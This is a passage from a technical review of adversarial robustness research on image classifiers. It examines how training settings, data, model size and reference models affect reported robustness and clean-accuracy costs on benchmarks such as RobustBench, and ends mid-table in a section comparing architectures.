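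### Settings that vary from paper to paper

Pang and colleagues collected the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 adversarial training methods. The initial learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, the number of passes through the data from 30 to 300, and the batch size (the number of images used for each update) from 32 to 256. Only two, TRADES and the model from Rice and colleagues, used early stopping. Weight decay, a setting that pulls the network's weights towards zero, was 0.0001 for four methods, 0.0002 for nine and 0.0005 for eight.

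To measure what such differences are worth, Pang and colleagues changed one setting at a time in plain PGD training. These are their results for weight decay on a WideResNet-34-10:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

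Using the smallest weight decay instead of the largest lowers robust accuracy by 7.2 points under PGD and 5.8 under AutoAttack, but hardly changes clean accuracy. TRADES originally used 0.0002, and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. Their code also differed in how the training attack started and in how batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, worked during the attack. Pang and colleagues estimate that switching between the two sets of settings changes robust accuracy by about 5 points, as much as many claimed improvements.

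TRADES itself had been held back by its recipe. On a WideResNet-34-20, raising its weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased clean accuracy from 85.48% to 86.43% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.59% to 54.39%. That put it ahead of every model then on the AutoAttack leaderboard that used no extra data. On the narrower WideResNet-34-10, TRADES scored 53.83% with the larger weight decay, 1.6 points more than PGD training with the same value. With the smaller one it scored 50.94%, which is 1.3 points less than PGD training with the larger one. So the choice of weight decay is enough to decide which method appears to win. (At equal weight decay, the more robust TRADES model was also 2 points less accurate on clean images.)

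The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, made a similar difference. On a ResNet-18, Pang and colleagues measured 48.51% accuracy under AutoAttack with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, 44.04% with Adam and 42.39% with AdamW. This doesn't show that AdamW is worse in general, because they used an initial learning rate of 0.0001 for Adam and AdamW but 0.1 for the other optimisers, and tested only one schedule for reducing it. But at these settings, a defence trained using SGD with momentum would start about 6 points ahead of a baseline trained with AdamW. Clean accuracy would be a poor way to detect this kind of gap, since the Adam model was slightly more accurate on clean images than the model trained using SGD with momentum.

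Some settings have to be tuned together. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 on the WideResNet-34-10 lowered accuracy under PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%, but raising the learning rate fourfold as well restored it to 55.49%. A researcher who copied the batch size from one paper and the learning rate from another could lose several points without changing the defence. Other settings mattered much less. Starting with a low learning rate and gradually raising it had almost no effect. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty, typically added half a point to one point. Pang and colleagues warn that label smoothing can mask gradients, so even that small gain needs checking with strong attacks.

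### Why weight decay affects robustness

With plain gradient descent, weight decay changes each update to

w ← w − η(∇L(w) + λw)

where w stands for the weights, η for the learning rate, L for the loss and λ for the strength of the weight decay. The added term shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if the training data keep pushing it up.

Pang and colleagues plotted slices through the space around images and found that a weight decay of 0.0005 left more room between the images and the decision boundary. A model classifies a clean image correctly if the image lies anywhere on the right side of the boundary, but an attack can still change the answer if the boundary is too close. This helps explain why a larger weight decay can improve robust accuracy while barely changing clean accuracy. A researcher who tunes a baseline by its clean accuracy would therefore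 see almost no reason to prefer one value over another.

Smaller weight decay also makes robust overfitting begin earlier, which might have explained the whole difference in robustness. To check, Pang and colleagues reduced the learning rate sooner for the models with smaller weight decay, just before they began to overfit. These models matched the clean accuracy of the model trained with a weight decay of 0.0005 but were still less robust.

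No single weight decay value is best against every attack. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) varied weight decay from 0.000001 to 0.01 and tested transfer attacks, which an attacker prepares on a different model, and query attacks, which rely on the target model's outputs. At 0.000004, clean accuracy was 87% and accuracy under transfer attacks was 41%. At 0.0005, clean accuracy rose to 95%, but accuracy under transfer attacks fell to zero. Accuracy under query attacks was about the same at both values and peaked in between. Pang and colleagues' preferred value is a good starting point for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but it may not suit other tests.

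### Weight decay against adversarial training

If weight decay has so much influence, it might serve as a defence in its own right. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, compared the two approaches, starting with a linear classifier for two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Let d(x) be the distance from an input to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The loss on that input is

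log(1 + exp(−‖w‖ · y d(x)))

Weight decay keeps ‖w‖ small, which makes the loss change more gradually with distance from the decision boundary. Inputs that the model already classifies correctly then still contribute to the loss, so training uses whole classes rather than only the few points near the boundary. Adversarial training replaces the signed distance y d(x) with y d(x) − ε, as if every input were ε closer to the wrong side of the boundary. Galloway and colleagues describe weight decay as scaling the loss and adversarial training as shifting the data. The shift causes problems when ε is larger than the real distances, because most of the training data then appear to be on the wrong side.

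One experiment tested classifiers on handwritten 3s and 7s, using an attack that takes a single large gradient step. An earlier linear classifier had an error of 99% under this attack. Strong weight decay reduced the error to 64%. A classifier with much weaker weight decay reached 59%, but its initial weights were the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, which alone gave an error of about 60%. In both cases, clean error rose from 1.6% to about 4%. Adversarial training did much better against the attack used in training, with an error of about 29% and a similar clean error. But an attacker who completely changed a few well-chosen pixels could reduce the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy to chance, while the classifier with weight decay was reasonably robust to both attacks.

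On CIFAR-10, Galloway and colleagues compared Mądry and colleagues' model with a four-layer network that used weight decay and had 0.4% as many parameters. The larger model was more accurate under PGD attack at the usual budget of 8/255. The small network overtook it only above about 40/255, far beyond what the defence was designed to resist. The small network was more accurate when many pixels were swapped at random, scoring 63.1% to the larger model's 31.7% with 26% of pixels swapped.

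Galloway and colleagues concluded that weight decay is the sounder method, but this experiment can't support such a general claim. The two models differ in architecture as well as weight decay, and the small network's training appears to have included adversarial examples too. Comparing the small network with and without weight decay is more informative. For budgets below 16/255, weight decay usually added 3 to 6 points of accuracy under PGD. An effect of that size is a good reason to hold weight decay equal when comparing defences, although weight decay is not a substitute for adversarial training at the usual budget.

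### Data, model size and compute

Extra training data can have a much larger effect than any of these settings. RobustBench includes two entries from *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024), which introduces a new training loss, and two from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which uses images from a better generator. Three of these four make a useful comparison:

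| Entry | Network | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled loss | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 85.31% | 57.09% |
| Decoupled loss | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| Better diffusion models | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |

Of the two entries with the new loss, the one trained with synthetic images scores 10.6 points higher, even though its network is shallower. The two entries with the same network and number of synthetic images but different losses are only 0.4 points apart. Other settings may differ between the papers, so this gap only approximates the new loss's effect. But comparing the 67.73% model with an older defence trained only on CIFAR-10 would greatly overestimate that effect.

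Model size also has a large effect. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) has three leaderboard entries, each trained with 100 million synthetic images. Robust accuracy rises from 58.50% for a PreActResNet-18 to 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for a WideResNet-70-16. Clean accuracy differs by only 1.4 points between the smallest and largest networks, but robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy rises from 67.0% to 74.5%. Correcting for clean accuracy would therefore leave most of the effect of size.

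Models trained on the same number of synthetic images can differ in robust accuracy because some images are more realistic than others. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) used a classifier trained to recognise generated images to sort six million of them by how artificial they looked, and divided them into ten equal groups. It then trained a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 training images plus one group at a time. Robust accuracy differed by up to 4 points between groups, and the most realistic images gave the best result.

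Some of the robustness gained by training on synthetic images may come from their resemblance to the test set. Pan, Tang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) that large synthetic datasets contain images that resemble test images more closely than the original training images do. Robustness also improved most on the test images with the closest matches. Training on a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, could give about the same robustness as training on all of them. Pan and colleagues argue that leaderboards may therefore overestimate robustness on new images. Their evidence fits that explanation, but realistic images might also be better training material in general. Testing the same models on newly collected photographs would help to distinguish between these explanations.

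Training two defences with the same amount of computation doesn't remove every advantage, because researchers can use that computation in different ways. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind the leaderboard's top entry, used 238 training runs to predict robustness from model size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. It found that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network a third of the size, trained with the same amount of computation, was 1 point more accurate under AutoAttack because the computation was better divided between model size and data.

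### Tests under a common recipe

Researchers can remove many of these differences by retraining all the methods themselves. Pan and Yao did this for the fast adversarial training methods in their benchmark, most of which save time by using a single attack step per training image. They used the same network, number of passes, optimiser, weight decay and data for every method, and chose each model's final version using held-out training images. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 fast methods scored higher under AutoAttack than plain PGD training, one of them by only a hundredth of a point. None scored higher than PGD training with weight averaging. Pan and Yao describe weight averaging as part of the common recipe, so the averaged version is the fair baseline.

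PGD training with weight averaging also came first on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a fast method called LIET was ahead by 0.1 points, less than the variation between training runs. LIET took less than half as long to train on all three datasets, so the fast methods' advantage is mainly shorter training time. Pan and Yao trained every model three times, and the AutoAttack accuracy of one method, ELLE, had a standard deviation of 25 points on CIFAR-10. With that much variation, reporting only the best run could make luck look like a large gain.

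The benchmark also makes small changes easier to test. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) used the benchmark's code for single-step adversarial training and replaced only the attack step, so any reliable difference from the original method must come from the new attack step.

Using the same training settings for every method can still favour some methods over others. NuAT, which came second on CIFAR-10, scored only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, against 26.90% for PGD training with weight averaging. NuAT may be a poor method for harder datasets or may need different settings there, and a benchmark with fixed settings doesn't show which. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) criticises earlier benchmarks for using one set of settings throughout, and tunes each combination separately. It adapts 40 pretrained networks to six small image datasets, using either TRADES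 or classic adversarial training and three ways of updating the weights, which gives 1,440 configurations in total.

TRADES did better overall in these tests, especially on large networks, so at least some differences between defences remain after tuning. However, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* limited the total computation for tuning instead of giving every network the same number of trials. Even with separate tuning, networks that take more computation to train could therefore be further from their best settings, which matters when researchers compare transformers with convolutional networks.

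### When the recipe is part of the defence

Designers of a defence could object that a good training recipe is a legitimate part of their work. TRADES, for example, included early stopping in its published code. Someone who wants a robust model can use the whole package, so its total score is the right number for them, whether the loss, the data or the weight decay produced it.

A claim that a new loss improves robustness needs a baseline with the same early stopping, data and weight decay. If the baseline improves just as much with these settings, the gain comes from them rather than the loss. Pang and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 on a WideResNet-34-10 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.5 points for plain PGD training and 2.9 for TRADES. Two forms of adversarial training that need less computation gained 1.1 and 1.4 points. Plain PGD training gained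 most, so there is no reason to credit the benefit of larger weight decay to the newer methods.

Some settings, such as the balance parameter in TRADES, have no equivalent in plain PGD training. Researchers can then give both methods the same tuning effort, using held-out images and a similar number of trials. A training recipe might also help a defence more than it helps the baseline, and then the defence deserves credit for the extra gain. Researchers can measure that gain only by training both methods with both recipes.

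## What adversarial training costs in clean accuracy

Even with a good training recipe, adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on clean images. Zhang and colleagues' WideResNet-34-10 classified 95.29% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly after ordinary training. The same architecture reached 85.49% with PGD adversarial training and 84.92% with TRADES. Users get this lower accuracy whether or not anyone attacks the model. The drop also affects how researchers read results, because some treat it as the normal sign of a working defence.

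### VanillaBench

Bunzel measured the cost for all 186 defended models that RobustBench listed in four tracks. The accuracy gap is negative when the defended model is worse than the standard one on clean images. Its size depends heavily on the choice of standard model. Bunzel took some references from Papers with Code, a site that collected published results, and looked up others for each defended model's architecture. The mean gaps, in percentage points, are:

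| Track | Models | Best standard model | Median standard model | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

(Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables. One puts every robust CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy, although the tables give a mean of 87.49%.)

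The gap to the best standard model is relevant to someone who could use any classifier. It includes the accuracy lost to adversarial training, but also the effects of larger networks and more data. The median standard model is a more typical alternative, and the choice between the two matters most on ImageNet, where standard models range from 38.1% to 91.0% accuracy. Bunzel also compared each defended model with the best standard model published by the same year, to allow for progress in ordinary classification. This changed the mean gaps by no more than 0.12 points, because the best standard accuracy hardly changed during the years when most of the defended models appeared.

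Only the comparison by architecture comes close to isolating the effect of adversarial training, because it holds the network roughly constant. The data and training recipe can still differ.

The choice of standard model for comparison can change a practical decision. RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 entry is 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than the leaderboard's standard model, which fails on every attacked image. The robust entry therefore classifies more images correctly overall once attackers alter more than about 1.5% of them. Compared with a standard model that has the record clean accuracy of 99.50%, the threshold rises to about 7.3%, assuming that model also fails on every attacked image.

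### Problems with the references

For 94 of the 184 models with an architecture reference, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact network and used that of a related network. For example, the reference for the WideResNet-70-16 is the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the smaller WideResNet-40-8, 95.34%. That is lower than the 96.0% listed for the WideResNet-28-10, so it probably understates the accuracy the WideResNet-70-16 can reach. On the ℓ2 track, three defended models with a WideResNet-70-16 beat this reference by 0.17 to 0.40 points. No model with an exact match on that track beats its reference.

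Exact architecture matches have problems too, because two research groups can train the same network to different accuracies. The closest exact match on the ℓ2 track is a defended WideResNet-28-10 with 95.16% clean accuracy, 0.84 points below Bunzel's reference. Croce and colleagues list a standard WideResNet-28-10 at 94.78%, which would put the same defended model 0.38 points ahead.

The mean CIFAR-100 gap of −17.5 points appears to contain an error. Bunzel puts the track's top model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its reference. That reference must be 95.34%, which is the WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task with ten classes instead of 100. The largest gap on the track, −34.48 points, is consistent with the same error. Nine of the 38 CIFAR-100 models contain a WideResNet-70-16. If all nine were compared with 80.75%, the CIFAR-100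 accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10, the mean gap would shrink to about −14.0 points. That agrees with the figure for exact matches, which the error doesn't affect.

On ImageNet, the references come from the original training recipes in torchvision, a widely used software library. The original recipe gives a ResNet-50 an accuracy of 76.13%, while a newer one brings the same network to 80.86%. A defended ResNet-50 on RobustBench with 64.02% clean accuracy is therefore 12.1 or 16.8 points behind, depending on the reference. The fairest reference would use the defended model's own recipe without the attacks. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports something close to this, with standard training for three sizes of a transformer called XCiT, which reached 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65%. The adversarially trained versions on RobustBench are 8.0, 7.7 and 8.9 points lower. These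 gaps are close to Bunzel's ImageNet mean of 8.5 points, which suggests that the older references don't distort that average much.

Bunzel also tried to exclude standard models that had used extra training data, but the best standard model stayed the same on every track. On ImageNet it is CoCa, which learned from billions of outside images, so the filter clearly failed there. The CIFAR-10 record of 99.50% matches the published result of ViT-H/14, a transformer first trained on about 300 million outside images. The gaps to the best model "without extra data" therefore still include the benefit of extra data. The comparison by architecture can instead understate how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses, because many defended models trained on millions of synthetic images and their standard counterparts generally didn't.

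A stronger attack has since changed the robustness figures. Bunzel's most robust model on every track used MeanSparse, an addition to an already defended model that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 75.28%. RobustBench reports that this fell to 73.10% under an attack that replaced the MeanSparse step with a smoother approximation when computing gradients. The same model without MeanSparse scores 73.71%, so the apparent gain of 1.6 points from MeanSparse became a loss of 0.6. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lowered the figure from 44.78% to 42.25%, also slightly below the model without MeanSparse. Other models now lead all four tracks. The estimated loss of clean accuracy hardly changes, since the old and new CIFAR-10 leaders differ by only 0.08 points on clean images.

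### The cost varies with the defence and the task

A defence often has a setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness. TRADES trains a model f to minimise

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term penalises wrong answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the model's outputs on a clean image and on its attacked version, and 1/λ sets the weight of this penalty. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight and tested the resulting models with PGD:

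| Weight 1/λ | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.41% | 91.09% | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 99.28% | 94.75% | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 99.16% | 95.65% | 81.72% | 50.64% |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the weight TRADES places on robustness from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Increasing it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, where the images are much easier to classify, even the largest weight barely lowered clean accuracy. A single figure for the clean accuracy lost to TRADES is therefore hard to interpret without the weight and the dataset.

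Adversarial training can improve clean accuracy. *RobustART* (2021) trained models on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, with a tiny attack budget of 0.5/255. This raised the clean accuracy of transformers and MLP-Mixers, which are networks without convolutions, but lowered that of convolutional networks. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial training also helped when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, because the attacked images served as additional training examples. With more data, the adversarially trained models had lower clean accuracy than standard ones.

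### A task where the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the cost may come from the task itself, in which case no better training method could remove it. They prove this for an artificial task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} ~ N(ηy, 1)

If p is 0.95, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random number whose mean is shifted very slightly towards the correct class, so one alone is almost useless. The average of the weak features is very informative, though, because most of the noise cancels out. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, this average lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and a classifier that uses it is right more than 99% of the time.

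An attacker who may change every feature by ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift all the weak features from ηy to −ηy. They then look exactly like the weak features of the other class, and the averaging classifier's accuracy drops below 1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 barely affects it.

No other classifier can avoid the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

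(p / (1 − p)) · δ

which is 19δ when p = 0.95. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The limit follows from counting 100 typical inputs. In 95 of them, the strong feature and the weak ones all point to the correct class. In the other five, the strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes one mistake in 100, so it can get at most one of those five wrong. When the two kinds of feature disagree, it must therefore follow the weak ones at least four times out of five. Suppose an attacker reverses the weak features in the 95 inputs where the strong feature is correct. The classifier can't distinguish these from ordinary inputs with a misleading strong feature, so it still follows the weak features at least four times out of five, and is now wrong when it does. It therefore classifies at most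 a fifth of the 95 correctly, which is 19.

In the linear case that Tsipras and colleagues analyse, ordinary training produces a classifier with more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training produces one that ignores the weak features and gets 95% with or without the attack. The 4-point drop in clean accuracy would remain with unlimited data, because the weak features help on clean inputs but are easy to manipulate.

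Zhang and colleagues split robust error into natural error and boundary error. This split holds for every classifier, including one for which both errors are zero, so it doesn't by itself imply a conflict between clean accuracy and robustness. Their example with alternating bands does produce a conflict, but only because the classes touch. Whether real images produce the same conflict depends on how their classes are arranged.

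### The reply from class separation

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart classes are in real image datasets. For every test image, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

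| Dataset | Usual attack budget ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 |

Colour values here run from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is about 8/255. Distances within the training sets were similar, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) also measured CIFAR-10 in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, combining its training and test images. Half the smallest distance between classes was 27/255, more than three times the usual budget of 8/255.

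Yang and colleagues call classes r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that r-separated classes allow a classifier with perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy for perturbations up to r. Their classifier computes the distance from an input to each class,

f(x)ᵢ = dist(x, class i) / r

and chooses the class with the smallest value. An unmodified input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. An attacker who moves it by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the answer stays the same. The function f also changes gradually, by at most 1/r per unit of distance. Yang and colleagues call this property local Lipschitzness and expect robust networks to need it.

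They conclude that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification. They argue that the task Tsipras and colleagues constructed differs from real image data because its classes overlap. The strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class, and the noise in the weak features is unbounded, so an input from one class can in principle be arbitrarily close to one from the other.

However, measuring distances in a sample can't establish that the underlying classes are separated. A sample from Tsipras and colleagues' task would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, the noise makes two inputs from opposite classes almost certain to differ by more than 2 in at least one feature, which is more than 30 times the attacker's limit of 0.06. Even among hundreds of millions of pairs, none is likely to be much closer. Yet by the theorem, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust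 on new inputs from that task. A classifier that memorised the sample could be perfect on those points, but it wouldn't generalise.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this limitation, saying that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. But they argue that close pairs of images from different classes are too rare to appear in the test sets. The separation rules out the explanation that the attack budget is large enough to turn one photograph in the dataset into another with a different label, but not the explanation that standard models rely on many weak patterns that an attacker can reverse.

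The distances between existing images also don't show what an attacked image looks like. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* examined 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that its best model got wrong under attack. Using human volunteers and GPT-4, it classified 727 of the attacked images, about 7% of the whole test set, as invalid because the original object was unrecognisable or the attack had added signs of another class. These images violate the usual assumption that an attack leaves the true class unchanged, even though no image of another class in the dataset is within the attack's allowed distance. Perfect robust accuracy at 8/255 would therefore require answers that people consider wrong, and training a model to give them might also harm its clean accuracy.

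### Failure to generalise

Experiments by Yang and colleagues give more direct evidence that current methods are at least partly responsible for the loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained model classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly, but 83.51% of clean test images. Under PGD attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.51% on test images. So the network was large enough to be accurate and robust on the images it had seen, but it did much worse on new ones. The standard model's clean accuracy fell by 6.2 points between training and test images, compared with 16.3 points for the adversarially trained model.

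Yang and colleagues then tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation. These are their CIFAR-10 results:

| Training method | Clean accuracy, without → with dropout | Robust accuracy, without → with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.81% → 93.87% | 0% without dropout |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.51% → 85.20% | 43.51% → 43.07% |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 85.55% → 86.43% | 46.63% → 49.01% |
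| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.46% → 84.69% | 48.58% → 52.32% |

Adding dropout to TRADES improved both clean and robust accuracy, so at least part of the earlier loss in clean accuracy was avoidable. On SVHN, with a TRADES weight of 3, dropout raised accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% on clean images and from 54.37% to 62.41% under attack. But the best defended CIFAR-10 model was still more than 7 points less accurate than the standard one on clean images, and these results don't show how much of that gap could be closed.

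More recent papers still disagree about the cause. Prach and Lampert (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, since people usually are, and look for an explanation in the difficulty of generalising robustly. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier noted that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because models use fragile patterns that people ignore. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) describes a widely accepted view that adversarial training produces more complicated decision boundaries, which work less well on new images. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still calls the trade-off hard to handle, and lists both conflicts in the data and fragile but useful features among the explanations.

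These explanations are compatible. A robust model could lose some clean accuracy because it has to give up fragile patterns, and some because its training method generalises poorly. No experiment has yet separated the two effects on real images, so nobody knows the smallest possible loss for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

### Clean accuracy as evidence about a defence

Believing that adversarial training must reduce clean accuracy can make a weak result look normal. *FrameShield* (2025), a defence for systems that detect unusual events in video, loses clean accuracy with adversarial training. The paper calls this loss intrinsic to robust training and "not a sign of underperformance", citing the same system's competitive clean accuracy without adversarial training. That comparison helps show that adversarial training causes the loss, but a different training method might have achieved the same robustness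 with a smaller loss.

Several defences on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard lost clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness:

| Entry | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Jacobian adversarially regularised networks | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Top entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ClusTR | 91.03% | 0.00% |
| Manifold regularisation | 90.84% | 1.35% |
| Restricting the hidden space | 89.16% | 0.28% |

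The second and third rows have almost the same clean accuracy, but their robust accuracies are more than 73 points apart. Bunzel's average for this track also includes failed defences among its 98 models. The smallest clean-accuracy gap among its exact architecture matches is 2.18 points, which is exactly the difference between the manifold regularisation model, a ResNet-18, and Bunzel's ResNet-18 reference of 93.02%. So the defence that appears to lose the least clean accuracy in that group provides very little robustness.

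A model that loses more clean accuracy isn't necessarily more robust. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a method that penalises large gradients reduced clean accuracy to 80.74%, lower than any version of TRADES they tested. Its robust accuracy was 21.32%, less than half that of any TRADES version.

Evaluators can't dismiss a defence just because its clean accuracy hasn't fallen. On MNIST, adversarial training raised the robust accuracy of Yang and colleagues' smaller network from 59.83% to 97.21%, and its clean accuracy was 0.11 points higher than with standard training. On CIFAR-10, a system that combines an accurate network with a robust one has 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy, both higher than RobustBench's standard model. Its designers used a second large network and 50 million synthetic images, so this doesn't show that robustness comes without a trade-off.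 Evaluators need a strong attack to test whether a defence works, and a standard model with the same network, data and training recipe to measure how much clean accuracy it loses.

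## Architectures that differ in robustness before any defence

Undefended networks already differ in how easily an attacker can fool them, so a defended model and its standard counterpart need the same architecture. At the usual attack budgets, these differences are hard to see because almost every undefended network has zero accuracy under attack. They appear when researchers use much smaller budgets or measure the smallest change to an input that causes an error.

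### Eighteen undefended networks

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* measured that smallest change for 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven families, with between 0.5 million and 144 million parameters. Their accuracy ranged from 41.5% for the smallest MobileNet, a network designed for phones, to 82.7% for NASNet, whose building blocks came from an automated search.

The experimenters drew 1,000 images at random and attacked each network only on those it classified correctly. In the main tests, the attacker had to make the network give a specific wrong answer, picked at random. I-FGSM, a close relative of PGD, searched for small ℓ∞ changes, and the Carlini–Wagner attack for small ℓ2 changes. Both succeeded on nearly every image for every network, so their success rates barely distinguished the 18 networks.

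The size of the change did differ. Six networks lay on the accuracy–robustness frontier: AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-v2-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. The experimenters fitted a curve to these six:

ℓ∞ distortion = [2.9 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2] × 10⁻²

AlexNet's accuracy is 56.9%, so ln(1 − 0.569) = −0.842 and the predicted distortion is about 0.038. NASNet's accuracy is 82.7%, so ln(1 − 0.827) = −1.754 and the predicted distortion is about 0.011. If colour values run from 0 to 1, these distortions are about 9.6/255 and 2.8/255. Halving a network's error rate lowers the predicted distortion by 0.020.

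The least accurate network on the frontier therefore needed the largest changes, but this doesn't show that low accuracy makes a network robust. The downward slope comes partly from selection, since a more accurate network on any such frontier must be less robust. The formula also can't hold for much more accurate classifiers, because it predicts a distortion of zero at 88.2% accuracy, and Bunzel lists standard ImageNet models with up to 91.0%.

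Networks with similar accuracy can differ widely in robustness. MobileNet-0.50-160, which lies away from the frontier, has 59.1% accuracy, only 2.2 points more than AlexNet. Yet it was among the most vulnerable of the 18 networks, while AlexNet was the most robust. It is also far smaller, with 1.4 million parameters to AlexNet's 60 million, but size doesn't explain the overall pattern. ResNet-v2-152 has as many parameters as AlexNet, and the formula gives it a distortion of only 0.018. Networks from the same family tended to have similar robustness whatever their size.

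The same MobileNet would have looked very robust if judged by the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack at high confidence. The attack's confidence setting, κ, requires the raw output for the target class to exceed every other output by at least κ. At κ = 40, the success rate against this MobileNet was close to zero. The range of raw outputs varies between networks, so a gap of 40 can be much harder to reach on one than on another, regardless of how small an input change would fool each network.

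Because the attacks covered only each network's own correct answers, NASNet's set of roughly 830 images probably included harder ones than AlexNet's 570. The experimenters therefore repeated the attacks on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, and the trend remained. (The paper prints the same ℓ∞ formula for this check as for another experiment, which may be a slip, but the ℓ2 formula for the 327 images still puts AlexNet's distortion several times above NASNet's.)

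The size of the gap depends on the measure. CLEVER, a statistical estimate of the smallest change that could fool a network, doesn't rely on a particular attack. AlexNet is about twice as robust as NASNet by the curve fitted to CLEVER scores, and more than three times as robust by the I-FGSM curve. Either gap is large enough to be mistaken for the effect of a successful defence if researchers compare a defended network from one family with an undefended network from another.

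### Early claims about transformers

Convolutional networks slide small filters over an image and combine what they find into larger patterns, layer by layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention, which lets every patch draw on information from all the others. In 2021, several groups reported that transformers were harder to attack. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, reached this conclusion from tests on 1,000 ImageNet images. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, found large differences between undefended networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one step in colour value:

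| Network | Type | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-SAM-B/16 | transformer | 76.7% | 59.8% |
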